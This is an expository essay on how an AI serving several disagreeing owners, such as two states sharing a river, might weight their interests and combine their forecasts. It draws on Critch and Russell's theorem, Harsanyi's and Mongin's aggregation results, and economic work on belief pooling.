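This holds in general. Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, proved that the probability a Bayesian gives to a true hypothesis will, on average, rise or stay the same after new evidence. Each state thinks its own beliefs are true, so each expects it to look more and more likely that the imaginary coin landed its way.

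A state could sign a treaty knowing that it will probably lose a little weight in any given year, and still expect to gain overall. Francetich and Kreps give an example that shows the same pattern. Alice thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a die is loaded to land on five one time in five. A five will raise her estimate to about 11.8 percent, and any other number will lower it to about 9.6 percent. If the die is loaded, her estimate will fall on four throws out of five, but its average after one throw will be 10.06 percent, slightly above where she started.

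### How fast the weights move

The speed depends on how much better one state predicts. Suppose the AI makes a series of independent yes-or-no observations, and the true chance of a yes is 60 percent. State A says 60 percent and state B says 50 percent. Each yes multiplies the odds in A's favor by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each no multiplies them by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The logarithm of the odds therefore changes on average by

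$$0.6\ln 1.2+0.4\ln 0.8\approx 0.020$$

per observation. This number is the *relative entropy* of the truth with respect to B's forecast, a standard measure of how wrong a forecast is. Odds of 100 to 1 correspond to a logarithm of about 4.6, so from equal weights A typically reaches them after about 230 observations. Larger disagreements take much less time to settle.

| True chance of a yes | A's forecast | B's forecast | Average change in log odds | Observations until A leads 100 to 1 |
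|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 50% | 0.020 | about 230 |
| 60% | 60% | 40% | 0.081 | about 57 |
| 75% | 75% | 25% | 0.549 | about 8 |
| 90% | 90% | 10% | 1.758 | about 3 |

The disagreement in the first row would take more than two centuries to settle with one observation a year, but less than eight months with one a day.

These are averages. After 230 observations, there is still about a 6 percent chance that luck has put B ahead of A, even though A's forecast is exactly right.

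Luck matters even more when both states are equally wrong. Suppose the true chance of a wet year is 50 percent, so that Upland's 75 percent and Lowland's 25 percent are equally far off. Neither state has a lasting advantage, but each wet year triples Upland's weight relative to Lowland's, and each dry year divides it by three. After 16 years, there is about a 45 percent chance that one state leads by at least 81 to 1. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, describe the same behavior among traders whose beliefs are equally inaccurate. Each trader's share of the wealth repeatedly approaches 100 percent but never settles.

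### An agent on a frozen lake

The theorem was first tried out on a computer by Critch and Russell with Nishant Desai.

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (NeurIPS 2018), Desai, Critch and Russell built a simple agent that follows the rule and watched how it behaved.

The agent moves north, south, east or west on a grid representing a frozen lake. Principal 1 wants it to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. Principal 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that the ice is slippery, so each move has a 0.2 probability of sliding the agent to a neighboring square it did not intend. The agent always knows where it is, but not which principal is right about the ice. The researchers computed its policy with a method that finds the best plan at a limited number of sample beliefs, here 331.

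The agent first ran on a lake where no move ever fails. It set off toward goal 2, in the top right corner. Principal 1 had given each successful move a probability of 1 and principal 2 had given it 0.8, so each move multiplied the odds in principal 1's favor by 1.25. After eight moves, the odds had grown by a factor of about 6. At frame 9, the agent turned downward and went to goal 1.

The same policy behaved very differently on a slippery lake, where the agent's first move failed. Principal 1 had considered this impossible, so its likelihood fell permanently to zero and the agent went to goal 2. Had principal 1 allowed even a 1 percent chance of slipping, the failed move would have shifted the odds against it by a factor of only 20. Under this rule, a state should never claim to be certain about anything the AI might observe.

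The researchers also estimated how the losing principal would see its prospects along the way, since a disappointed party may be tempted to end the cooperation. For each situation the agent passed through, they ran 100 simulations in the world the loser believed in and averaged the reward. On the lake where no move failed, principal 2 kept expecting the agent to reach goal 2 until frame 9, when its estimate fell sharply. On the slippery lake, principal 1's estimate collapsed after the first move.

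The experiment confirms that an agent built this way settles bets as the theorem predicts, but only in a very small invented world. The three reviews published by NIPS (2018) make this and other criticisms. One reviewer wanted more experiments, including some where the agent can't fully observe its surroundings, since the theorem was written for such cases. Another objected to the name "reinforcement learning" because the agent calculates its policy from models it already has instead of learning from rewards.

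The most enthusiastic reviewer, who called the paper "conceptually genius", also doubted its practical value. People often prefer a fair arrangement to an efficient one that favors someone else, and they may be unwilling or unable to state their beliefs precisely enough for the method to work.

One reviewer argued that because accurate beliefs earn weight, the parties have a reason to report what they really think, which would solve the problem of cheating. Critch was less confident, and his solo paper lists honest reporting among the unsolved problems. The cake example supports him. Suppose Bob reports his beliefs truthfully, and Alice pretends to think that red and green are equally likely. If the cake is red, her weight rises to 5/6 and she gets all of it. If it is green, her weight falls to about 0.36, but she still gets half. By her real beliefs she now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 =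 29, up from 27, while Bob's expectation drops from 27 to 18. If Bob also pretends to be undecided, the robot cuts the cake in half whatever its color, and both are back to expecting 20.

### The same arithmetic in economics

Critch told Filan that the theorem did not appear until 2017 because researchers who studied sequential decisions and researchers who studied disagreement rarely worked together. Economists had come close much earlier. Robert Wilson's *The Theory of Syndicates* (1968) analyzed groups whose members must make a joint decision under uncertainty and share the payoff, but differ in their beliefs and tolerance for risk. A year earlier, his *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy* (1967) had worked out an efficient sequential policy for such a group in a special case. Critch and Russell's result is more general because it applies to any actions and outcomes, not just to the division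 of a payoff.

*Wilson's Theory of Syndicates Revisited* (Amershi and Stoeckenius, 1981) gives an example that shows how close the two subjects are. Two people share a payoff that depends on a number between 0 and 1. One thinks all numbers are equally likely, and the other thinks a number's likelihood is proportional to its size. Both have logarithmic utility, so doubling their money is always worth the same to them. In one efficient contract, each person's share is proportional to the probability density they gave the number that comes up. If it is 0.25, the first person gets two thirds of the payoff. If it is 0.9, the second person gets 64 percent.

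To an outsider, this pair would look like a single investor whose beliefs are the average of theirs. This doesn't hold in general. If the second person's utility is the square root of money instead, no single set of beliefs and utilities can represent the pair. A group with different beliefs can look like a single person if each member's share is a linear function of the total payoff. Wilson thought this condition was also necessary, but *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* (Amershi and Stoeckenius, 1983) showed that it isn't always.

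Later economists asked who ends up with the wealth in a market where traders disagree. In an efficient allocation, as Blume and Easley's survey explains, trader *i*'s effective weight at time *t* is

$$\lambda_i\,\delta_i^{\,t}\,\mathbb{P}^{i}(o)$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the starting weight, $\delta_i$ is the discount factor and $\mathbb{P}^{i}(o)$ is the likelihood. No treaty or central planner has to apply this formula. If traders can bet on every possible event, ordinary trading produces the same result, and with logarithmic utility and equal patience their shares of the wealth follow Bayes' rule exactly.

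The formula also shows that patience can outweigh accuracy. Suppose the forecasters who say 60 and 50 percent, when the truth is 60, make one observation a year. The accurate state has a discount factor of 0.9 and the inaccurate one 0.95. Accuracy moves the log odds by 0.020 a year toward the accurate state, and patience moves them by 0.054 the other way, so the less accurate state gradually gains almost all the weight. If they made an observation every month, the more accurate state would gain it instead.

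Sandroni (2000) showed in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* that among equally patient traders who choose how much to save, those who predict accurately prosper and drive the others out of the market. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) extended this result to every Pareto-optimal allocation in economies of limited size. In these economies, only beliefs and discount factors, not attitudes to risk, determine who survives in the long run.

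They also found that the market favors traders who can learn the truth and, among those, the ones with fewer unknowns to estimate. A state can therefore protect itself by being open to correction. Suppose a third state starts by treating every possible chance of a yes as equally likely, then learns from each observation. If 60 percent of observations are yeses, it will trail the perfectly accurate state by about 12 to 1 after 230 observations and 39 to 1 after 2,300. The state that keeps saying 50 percent will trail by about 100 to 1 and then 10<sup>20</sup> to 1.

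These results depend on traders being able to bet on everything they disagree about. Blume and Easley's survey gives an example in which they can't. Two people save by buying the same asset, which will double their money. One of them knows this, but the other expects it to triple and therefore saves more. The accurate saver can't bet against the optimist, so the accurate saver's share of their joint wealth shrinks from half to under 3 percent by the tenth period. A shared AI could have the same problem if its treaty let it adjust its priorities on some matters but not others.

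The results can also fail when the economy grows rapidly. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) models a growing economy, in which an investor's survival depends on risk aversion as well as on patience and accuracy.

A state with very little weight can be better off than a trader with very little money. If the AI can build Lowland's canal without making Upland worse off, it will do so even if Lowland's weight is tiny. A state with little weight loses out when both states want the same water, land or computing power.

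### Fairness and cooperation

Critch does not recommend the rule. In the 2020 interview with Filan, he called the theorem descriptive, meaning that it shows what an AI must do if its owners want a Pareto-optimal policy and judge it by their own beliefs at the start. He thought many bad outcomes could follow. A principal with inaccurate beliefs loses one small bet after another, and its weight goes "down and down and down". That principal agreed to cooperate only because it was wrong about how things would turn out. Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement, which rests on conflicting beliefs and conflicting values, *spurious unanimity*.

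Critch illustrated the danger with the podcast itself. Suppose he agrees to record with some software because he assumes it will protect his privacy, while Filan knows it won't. The deal looks good to both of them, but Critch's mistake harms him later. This example is in one way worse than anything in the theorem, because Filan is hiding what he knows, whereas the theorem assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Real negotiators also hide things, so states that adopted the formula could easily end up in Critch's position.

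Filan replied that people already accept institutions that reward knowledge, such as the stock market. Critch, who used to work in finance, answered that many people do not, and mentioned the Occupy Wall Street protests. He thought markets do some good but concentrate resources among those who can afford the best predictions. The same could happen with a shared AI. A rich state with more satellites, scientists and computers would probably forecast better than a poor one, and would gain influence over the AI in addition to its existing advantages.

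Critch sees a trade-off between fairness and cooperation. In the cake example, suppose the robot settles the bet only half the time and otherwise cuts the cake in half. Once the color is known, the loser can expect a utility of 10 instead of 0. But before they see the cake, Alice and Bob each expect 23.5 instead of 27. If each could get 25 by walking away, they would accept the original bet but reject this one. Critch did not know how to balance the two, though he thought fairness should be a constraint of some kind. When Filan asked how the work might do harm, Critch said someone might just take the formula and run it, leaving people who had been excited to sign up "really screwed over", though he considered this unlikely.

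He most wanted to add a way for the parties to share information before and during the AI's work. He said that preferences should be left alone, but that beliefs can improve when people compare what they know. His solo paper suggests that a state might even give up some of its starting weight in exchange for another state's data. Each disagreement the states resolved this way would leave them with one less thing to bet on, and if they resolved them all, the weights would stop moving.

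## Pooled beliefs: when agreement rests on conflicting expectations

Some disagreements will remain however much data the owners share, and an AI with shifting weights turns these disagreements into bets between them. An AI with pooled beliefs would decline such bets and sometimes reject a policy that all of its owners had asked for.

### The duel

The best-known argument for such an AI concerns two men who have agreed to fight a duel, though either can still back out. In the version in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004), each man gives a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to losing, which is fatal. A man therefore prefers to fight if he puts his chance of winning above 5/6, or about 83 percent. Both men are at least 85 percent sure of winning, so each expects a utility of at least 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 from fighting and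 wants to fight.

Anyone who used the same probabilities for both men and weighted their utilities equally would want to stop the fight. The utilities add up to 1 − 5 = −4 whoever wins, so the expected sum is −4 whether the first man's chance of winning is 85 percent, 50 percent or 10 percent. If they don't fight, the sum is 0.

States can make the same kind of agreement. Suppose Upland and Lowland ask their AI to give the whole river to Upland if the glacier that feeds it still exists in 2050, and to Lowland if the glacier has melted. Compared with sharing the river, winning it is worth 1 to either state and losing it is worth −5. Upland is 90 percent sure that the glacier will last, and Lowland is 90 percent sure that it won't. Each expects to gain 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 from the gamble, so both ask for it.

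An AI whose weights start equal and then shift would carry out the gamble. If the glacier lasts, Upland has 90 percent of the weight, so giving it the river scores 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, against 0 for sharing. An AI with one forecast and equal weights would refuse, because the two states lose 4 in total whether or not the glacier lasts.

Gilboa and his coauthors claim only that the two men's agreement to duel gives society no reason to approve of the duel, not that a duel should never take place.

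### Why one ordinary agent can't honor every agreement

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, considered a group that forms its beliefs from its members' beliefs alone and its values from their values alone, then maximizes expected utility. They required the group to adopt any belief that all its members share and to make Pareto-optimal choices. They proved that only a dictatorial rule for beliefs can meet these conditions.

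Mongin proved a related theorem in 1995, which Baccelli and Pivato (2020), in *Philippe Mongin (1950-2020)*, call his most celebrated result on the subject. He assumed that each party follows the axioms of the statistician Leonard Savage, and so acts on its own probabilities and utilities. If the joint agent obeys the same axioms and respects every unanimous strict preference, under some technical conditions it must copy either one party's probabilities or one party's utilities. Under the stronger Pareto condition, which makes all of Harsanyi's weights positive, no such agent exists.

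Suppose Upland and Lowland agree that a wheel stops on red 75 percent of the time. The AI compares two promises to Upland: a turbine hall if next year is wet, or the same hall if the wheel stops on red. Upland thinks a wet year is 75 percent likely, so it is indifferent. Lowland doesn't care about turbines, so it is indifferent too. The AI must therefore be indifferent, and if it gives Upland any weight, it must think a wet year is 75 percent likely. The same reasoning applies to a canal for Lowland, which thinks a wet year is 25 percent likely. If the AI gives Lowland any weight, it must also think a wet year is 25 percent likely. It can't believe both, so it must give one of the states no weight.

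Relaxing the axioms doesn't help much. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) derives another impossibility result for a much broader class of preferences than Savage's.

An AI with shifting weights can respect both states because it treats rain as likely when it plans for Upland and as unlikely when it plans for Lowland. If the weights start equal, it counts a turbine hall in a wet year at 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 of its value to Upland, and a canal in a wet year at 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 of its value to Lowland. In the proof with the hidden coin, the AI had Upland's utility function if Upland's model of the world was true and Lowland's if Lowland's was. The impossibility theorems don't apply to this AI because they are about ordinary agents, which have one probability for rain and one utility function that they use in any weather.

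Mongin explored this solution in general terms in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*. The impossibility disappears once an agent's utility may depend freely on the state of the world, but we can then no longer infer the agent's beliefs from its choices. The figure 0.375 could reflect a 75 percent chance of something at half its full value, or a 37.5 percent chance of something at full value. Mongin thought this sacrificed much of the point of Bayesian theory. When he added an assumption that fixes the probabilities, partial versions of the impossibility returned.

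An inspector who asks a pooled AI how likely rain is can expect one answer that explains all its choices, but an AI with shifting weights has no such answer. The economist Yves Sprumont has also worked out rules that respect every unanimous preference. In a draft of *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, Pivato and Tchouante (2022) point out that under these rules, too, the group no longer maximizes expected utility with one set of beliefs.

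### Mongin's argument from reasons

The theorems show that a joint agent can't satisfy all of their conditions at once, but they don't show which one it should give up. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, which he wrote in 1997, Mongin (2015) argued that it should give up the Pareto principle.

He imagined a poor country that could build a bridge to a fast-growing neighbor. One group of citizens expects the bridge to bring in so many foreign goods and people that the old way of life will disappear, and they are eager for that to happen. The other group loves the old way of life and expects so little traffic that the bridge will only make life slightly more convenient. An international organization will pay for the bridge as soon as everyone agrees to it, and both groups agree.

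Mongin thought that the organization should give this agreement no weight. Someone who decides for others needs reasons, and people's preference for the bridge isn't enough, since they may have overlooked something or may just be expressing a taste. The organization must look at why they prefer it, and their two sets of reasons contradict each other. It can't accept both, and the Pareto principle gives no way to choose between them. Mongin concluded that the organization has to decide on other grounds, not that it should reject the bridge.

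Such cases can arise even when beliefs differ only slightly. Suppose Upland thinks a wet year is 75 percent likely, Lowland thinks it is 70 percent likely, and a wheel stops on red 69 percent of the time. Upland then gives a 51.75 percent chance to a wet year together with red, and Lowland gives it 48.3 percent. If the AI has one flood barrier to award, both states prefer giving it to Upland in that event and to Lowland otherwise, rather than the reverse, because each thinks the odds are slightly in its favor. Mongin showed that under Savage's axioms any difference in beliefs, however small, creates infinitely many agreements like this.

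Such agreements can also arise over procedure. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes people who must choose a voting rule before they vote on an amendment. Supporters and opponents each believe that more than two thirds of voters are on their side, so both back a two-thirds rule. States that write a supermajority into the charter of a shared AI could be making the same mistake.

Mongin pushed his argument further than most economists would. In another version of the bridge story, everyone knows that the bridge will both end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group wants only the first effect and the other wants only the second, but both favor the bridge overall. Mongin held that this agreement isn't compelling either. That seems too strong for a treaty. States often accept packages in which each likes one half and puts up with the other, as when Upland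 trades water for electricity, and neither has to be wrong about anything. The objection is much stronger when the parties' forecasts conflict, because then at least one of them is mistaken.

### Which agreements should count?

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler limited the Pareto principle to policies whose possible results have the same probabilities in everyone's eyes. If all parties are indifferent between two such policies, the joint agent must be indifferent as well. It owes nothing to agreements that depend on disputed probabilities, such as the duel. They proved that a joint agent with its own probabilities $P_0$ and utilities $U_0$ meets this condition exactly when

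$$P_0=v_1P_1+\dots+v_nP_n,\qquad U_0=a_1U_1+\dots+a_nU_n+b$$

The utilities follow Harsanyi's formula, and the probabilities are also a weighted sum, with weights $v_i$ that add up to 1. The two sets of weights can be completely different. A state with excellent weather satellites could have most of the influence over the forecast but only an equal share over the goals. The theorem doesn't rule out zero or negative weights, so the states would need further conditions to exclude a dictator.

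A rule about agreed probabilities can also determine the disputed ones. The proof starts from an event that every party thinks is 50 percent likely. Each party is indifferent between getting a prize if the event happens and getting it if it doesn't, so the joint agent must be indifferent too, and must also think the event is 50 percent likely. In Savage's framework, events can be divided and recombined as finely as needed. This supplies enough agreed events to fix the joint agent's probability for every other event, and that probability has to be a weighted sum of the parties' probabilities.

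The condition is strict, however. It ignores any agreement on a policy whose odds are in dispute, even if the dispute makes no difference. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, compare two deals:

- Ann and Bill each stake a dollar on the price of oil a year from now. Ann puts the chance that it will be above $100 a barrel at two thirds, and Bill puts it at one third.
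- Agnes has an idea for a company that would earn $10 million if it succeeded and lose the initial $1 million if it failed. She thinks it is 90 percent likely to succeed but dares not risk her own money. Barry thinks it is only 30 percent likely, but he can afford the risk and puts up the money for half the profit.

The members of each pair disagree about the probabilities, but only Ann and Bill's deal depends on the disagreement, because no shared belief could make both of them want it. Agnes and Barry would still want their deal if they both put the chance at 90 percent, or both at 30 percent. The authors therefore accept an agreement if everyone it affects prefers it and there is at least one set of probabilities they could all share and still prefer it. They call this criterion *no-betting Pareto dominance*.

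They also proved that the second half of this test doesn't require knowing what anybody believes. An agreement fails if there are weights on the parties for which the weighted sum of utilities doesn't rise in any possible outcome. With equal weights, the duel fails because the sum falls from 0 to −4 whoever wins. The bet on the cake fails too, because one person gets 30 and the other nothing, whereas sharing gives them 40 in total. An inspector who knew the states' utilities could therefore check each clause of a treaty without asking for their secret forecasts.

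The shared belief in the test doesn't have to lie between the parties' actual beliefs. The authors reason that if each party may be wrong, all of them may be. This makes the test lenient, since it forbids only agreements that no single belief could justify for everyone. Gilboa and Samuelson later argued in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that it may still be too narrow for parties who can't settle on exact probabilities.

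The test can filter agreements, but it can't choose how to run a dam, because the parties disagree about most pairs of policies and the test doesn't rank those pairs. It was designed mainly for voluntary trade. A country considering war or nuclear plants has to decide for everyone at once, and for such decisions the test's designers refer back to the averages of the 2004 theorem. A shared AI makes many decisions of that kind, so it needs a forecast of its own.

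### How to merge the forecasts

The weighted average in the 2004 theorem is called *linear pooling*. *Geometric pooling* raises each party's probability for an outcome to a power that serves as the party's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales these products so that they add up to 1 across all outcomes. With two parties and equal weights, this means taking the square root of the product of their probabilities before rescaling.

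Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, returned to the duel to show why the choice matters. In his version, the second man may have a better weapon, and if he does, he will win. Both men then learn that he doesn't have the better weapon.

| | First man is stronger | Second man is stronger | Second man is better armed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man, before the news | 85% | 5% | 10% |
| Second man, before the news | 15% | 15% | 70% |
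| Linear pool, before the news | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Geometric pool, before the news | 50% | 12% | 37% |
| First man, after the news | 94% | 6% | 0 |
| Second man, after the news | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Linear pool, updated by Bayes' rule | 83% | 17% | 0 |
| Linear pool of the men's new beliefs | 72% | 28% | 0 |
| Geometric pool, either way | 80% | 20% | 0 |

A group that uses linear pooling puts 83 percent on the first man if it updates its old forecast, but 72 percent if it averages the men's new forecasts. Dietrich's second man doesn't mind dying, so the group gives a utility of 0.5 to a win by the first man and −2 to a win by the second. At 83 percent, the duel is worth 0.08 and the group should allow it. At 72 percent, it is worth −0.19 and the group should forbid it. The group could therefore plan to allow the duel if there turned out to be no special weapon, then forbid it after learning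 there was none. An agent like this can't keep to its plans, and others can exploit it for money.

With geometric pooling, it makes no difference whether the parties update their beliefs before or after pooling them. Dietrich proved that if there are at least three possible states of the world, the only rules that always update consistently, respond smoothly to changes in the parties' preferences and respect their unanimous indifference when they share all their beliefs are those that pool utilities linearly and probabilities geometrically.

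Linear pooling can still be consistent in special cases. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2025) found in *Consensus in Motion* that it is consistent if the parties initially agree on the probabilities of some set of propositions and all new information concerns that set.

An easier solution is for a shared AI to average the states' forecasts once, on its first day, and then update the result itself. Dietrich's theorem doesn't cover such an AI, because his rules calculate the group's beliefs from its members' current beliefs. The drawback is that a state couldn't later send in a better forecast it had worked out itself.

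This AI would also learn which party's forecasts to trust more. In Dietrich's example, the first man had put the chance of no special weapon at 90 percent and the second man at 30 percent. Bayes' rule therefore raises the first man's share of the linear pool from one half to three quarters, and 0.75 × 94 + 0.25 × 50 gives the 83 percent in the table. Shifting weights use the same arithmetic, but here an accurate party gains influence only over the forecast, and the weight the AI puts on each party's interests does not change.

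Geometric pooling lacks this feature. Suppose Upland gives every year a 75 percent chance of being wet and Lowland gives it 25 percent, whatever happened in earlier years. An equally weighted geometric pool makes every sequence of wet and dry years equally likely, so after eight wet years out of ten it still forecasts a 50 percent chance of a wet year. An equally weighted linear pool formed on the first day forecasts almost 75 percent by then, because Upland's share has grown to 729 times Lowland's.

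Geometric pooling can change a probability on which everyone agrees. Suppose both states give next year a 50 percent chance of being wet. Upland gives 49 percent to a dry, cold year and 1 percent to a dry, hot one, and Lowland gives the reverse. A geometric pool over these three outcomes raises the probability of a wet year to 78 percent. If the AI's designers had listed only "wet" and "dry", the probability would have stayed at 50 percent. Dietrich acknowledges that linear pooling is less sensitive to how people divide up the possibilities. For an AI that will observe the same river for decades, a linear pool formed at the start looks like the better choice.

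### Agreement that hides what the parties know

Linear and geometric averages can both be badly wrong when the parties have private information. Mongin described an urn with many black balls and a few white ones, say 10 percent. Two people each draw a ball in secret and put it back, and an observer then asks each of them how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn was even, meaning none or two. Someone who drew black will answer 90 percent, and someone who drew white will answer 10 percent. If both answer 10 percent, any such average is also 10 percent. But the observer can work out that both drew white, so the number was certainly even.

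Two intelligence agencies could easily be in this position, and the restricted condition of 2004 doesn't protect them, because they agree on the probability. Mongin and Pivato called the problem *complementary ignorance*. Dietrich gives a political example in which everyone is confident that leaving the European Union will harm the British economy. Some believe that government advisers predicted harm and can be trusted, while others believe that the advisers denied it and are always wrong. Their shared conclusion rests on contradictory beliefs about what the advisers said and whether to trust them. A better method of averaging can't fix this, but the parties often can by telling each other what they saw.

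The method for combining utilities need not also produce the forecast. In the published version of their paper (2024), Pivato and Tchouante argue that the weight each party deserves is a question of ethics and the chance of rain is a question of evidence, so one theorem shouldn't answer both. They rely on what they call *almost-objective uncertainty*. People who disagree strongly about how hard a croupier will spin a roulette wheel still agree closely on the chance of red. Similarly, Upland and Lowland may disagree about how full the reservoir will be next June, yet agree that the last digit of a very precise measurement is as likely to be odd as even.

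Pivato and Tchouante apply the Pareto principle only to policies that depend on things like that last digit. This is enough to show that the joint agent's utility must be a weighted sum of the parties' utilities, but it does not constrain the agent's forecasts. A second condition covers policies with two possible outcomes that all parties rank in the same order. If each party has exact probabilities, this condition requires the joint forecast to be a weighted average of theirs, but it does not constrain the utilities. In separate work on accumulating evidence (2022), Pivato derived the weighted sum of utilities by counting only agreements that last as the parties keep learning. On this approach, the states could negotiate the utility weights in a treaty and use whichever forecasting method has the best record.

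### States that can't name a probability

Few governments could honestly give a single probability that a glacier will melt. A government may be willing to say only that the chance lies between 20 and 80 percent. It can then judge one policy at least as good as another only if that holds for every probability in the range. Otherwise it reserves judgment.

The impossibility is less severe when each party holds a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Eric Danan and colleagues showed in 2016 that a joint agent can respect every such confident agreement and still give weight to all parties, as long as their ranges overlap and it uses only probabilities from the overlap. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Kurata and Nakamura (2025) asked whether the joint agent should also decline to call one policy at least as good as another when no party is prepared to do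 so.

In one example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, both put the chance of some event between 20 and 80 percent. A reform would give Ann 30 and Bob −70 if the event happens, and the reverse if it doesn't. The status quo gives both of them 0. Neither will judge the status quo at least as good as the reform, because Ann would expect to gain 10 from the reform if the chance were 80 percent, and Bob would expect to gain 10 if it were 20 percent. If society must withhold that judgment whenever they both do, it can't favor the status quo, although the reform costs the pair 40 in total whatever happens. Their agreement is spurious even though they have the same range of beliefs, since each relies on a different end of it. Kurata and Nakamura proved that if society always withholds a judgment that no party will make, it can give weight only to parties that assign the same exact probability to every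 event, or else to a single party.

They avoid this result by barring society from endorsing what no party endorses, but only when the parties want the same things. Suppose a reform would give both Ann and Bob 30 if an event happens and −70 if it doesn't, so that it is worthwhile only if the event's probability is above 70 percent. Ann puts that probability between 60 and 80 percent, and Bob puts it between 20 and 30. Neither will endorse the reform, but a society that took 80 percent from the top of Ann's range would. Under the new rule, society has to consider at least one weighted average of every pair of probabilities, one from each range. A single figure of 45 percent would satisfy the rule, but 80 percent would not. An AI built this way couldn't adopt one owner's boldest forecast and discard everyone else's doubts.

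### The cost of overruling an owner

Most of this theory was written for societies, which can overrule their citizens without losing them, but sovereign states can refuse to join. If a government learns that the joint AI will reject its preferred policy because of a forecast the government thinks is wrong, it has a good reason to build its own AI.

The objection goes beyond bargaining power. Ceron and Vergopoulos (2017), in *Aggregation of Bayesian preferences*, consider it paternalistic to set aside a party's beliefs, and odd to do so while calling that party rational. Alongside the duel, they discuss a father who can pay for three years of university for each of his two children, or for eight years for whichever does better on the next school test. Each child is pessimistic and sees a one-in-three chance of doing better. Each therefore expects 8/3 years (about 2.7) from the contest and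 prefers the certain three. But the contest produces eight years in total instead of six, so a father who maximized the total would force both children into a gamble that neither wants.

Ceron and Vergopoulos want a rule that forbids the duel but still pays for both children. Their rule gives weight γ to the sum of the parties' expected utilities under their own beliefs, and weight 1 − γ to the expected sum under a common belief. If the parties have equal weights and each duelist is 85 percent confident of winning, the rule forbids the duel when γ is below about 95 percent and pays for both children when γ is above 75 percent, so any value in between does both. In Critch and Russell's terms, an AI following this rule has an imaginary third principal who holds the common belief and cares equally about the other two. The theorem does not determine which γ the states should choose.

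The dam example shows how much can depend on whether states are free to leave. Suppose the states have their usual forecasts of 75 and 25 percent and equal starting weights. They can adopt the priority clause, which gives first claim on the water to Upland in a wet year and to Lowland in a dry one, or they can share the water equally in any weather. If they reach no deal, each builds a separate dam suited to its own forecast.

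| Arrangement | A state's utility if its forecast is right | A state's utility if its forecast is wrong | What each state expects | What each would expect at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority clause | 10 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Equal sharing | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Separate dams | 9 | 2 | 7.25 | 5.5 |

An AI with shifting weights carries out the priority clause. In a wet year, Upland has three quarters of the weight, so giving it first claim scores 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8, and sharing scores 7. An AI that pools the forecasts into even odds chooses equal sharing, because sharing scores 7 and the priority clause scores only 6.

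But each state expects 7.25 from its own dam, so neither will agree to equal sharing. The pooled AI is never built, and the states end up with separate dams, the worst of the three arrangements by the pooled forecast. Someone who fully trusted that forecast, but couldn't make the states stay, should offer them the priority clause. The no-betting test leads to the same conclusion. The clause fails the test as an improvement on equal sharing, because it lowers the states' combined utility from 14 to 12 whatever the weather. It passes as an improvement on separate dams, because both states would still prefer it at even odds.

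A smaller bet would be even better. Suppose the AI applies the priority clause with probability slightly over one quarter and otherwise shares the water. Each state then expects slightly more than 7.25 by its own forecast, enough to keep it in the agreement. Calculated at even odds, each state's expected value is almost 6.75, compared with 6 under the full clause. If a separate dam were worth only 6 to each state, the pooled AI could share the water without any bet. The case for letting states bet therefore depends on how good they think their alternatives are.

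The two designs behave more and more differently over time, unless the states come to agree about the weather. After eight wet years out of ten, an AI with shifting weights gives Upland 729 times as much weight as Lowland, and Lowland gets little except what Upland doesn't want. By then, an AI that pooled the forecasts linearly on its first day expects rain almost as confidently as Upland does, but it still gives a failed harvest in Lowland the same weight as at the start.

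## Who sets the starting weights?

Upland and Lowland can't derive their starting weights from any of the theorems. By Harsanyi's theorem, a joint agent with shared beliefs maximizes some weighted sum of the states' utilities, but Harsanyi did not identify the weights, as Peitler and Schlag (2024) point out in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*. Critch and Russell's theorem likewise holds for some pair of starting weights. An AI that starts with 99 percent of the weight on Upland can be just as Pareto-optimal as one that starts with half. Critch expected the parties to bargain over "how much" the machine prioritizes each of them, and the weights are a way to record the result.

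### Weights need scales

A state can double every number in its utility function without changing which gambles it prefers. In a weighted sum, this has the same effect as doubling its weight, because

$$w\,(2U)=(2w)\,U$$

Suppose a treaty gives each state a weight of one half, and Upland then doubles every number in the utility function it submits. The AI will act as if Upland had two thirds of the weight. Mongin and Pivato therefore call such weights meaningless until something restricts the utilities.

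An example shows how far apart the main proposals are. Suppose the AI's only job is to divide the river's water, and the states agree on all the facts. Each state's utility is the square root of its share, so a quarter of the river gives 0.5 and the whole river gives 1. Upland has one million people and Lowland has three million. Upland pays two thirds of the AI's cost. Without a deal, Upland could build a small dam and get a utility of 0.35, while Lowland would have no usable water and get 0.

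With these utilities, the AI divides the water in proportion to the squares of the weights. If Upland's weight is twice Lowland's, Upland gets four fifths of the water.

| Rule | Upland's weight for each unit of Lowland's | Upland's share of the water | Upland's utility | Lowland's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, utilities scaled from 0 to 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Weights by population | 0.33 | 10% | 0.32 | 0.95 |
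| Weights by contribution | 2 | 80% | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Nash bargaining | 1.33 | 64% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining | 1.26 | 61% | 0.78 | 0.62 |
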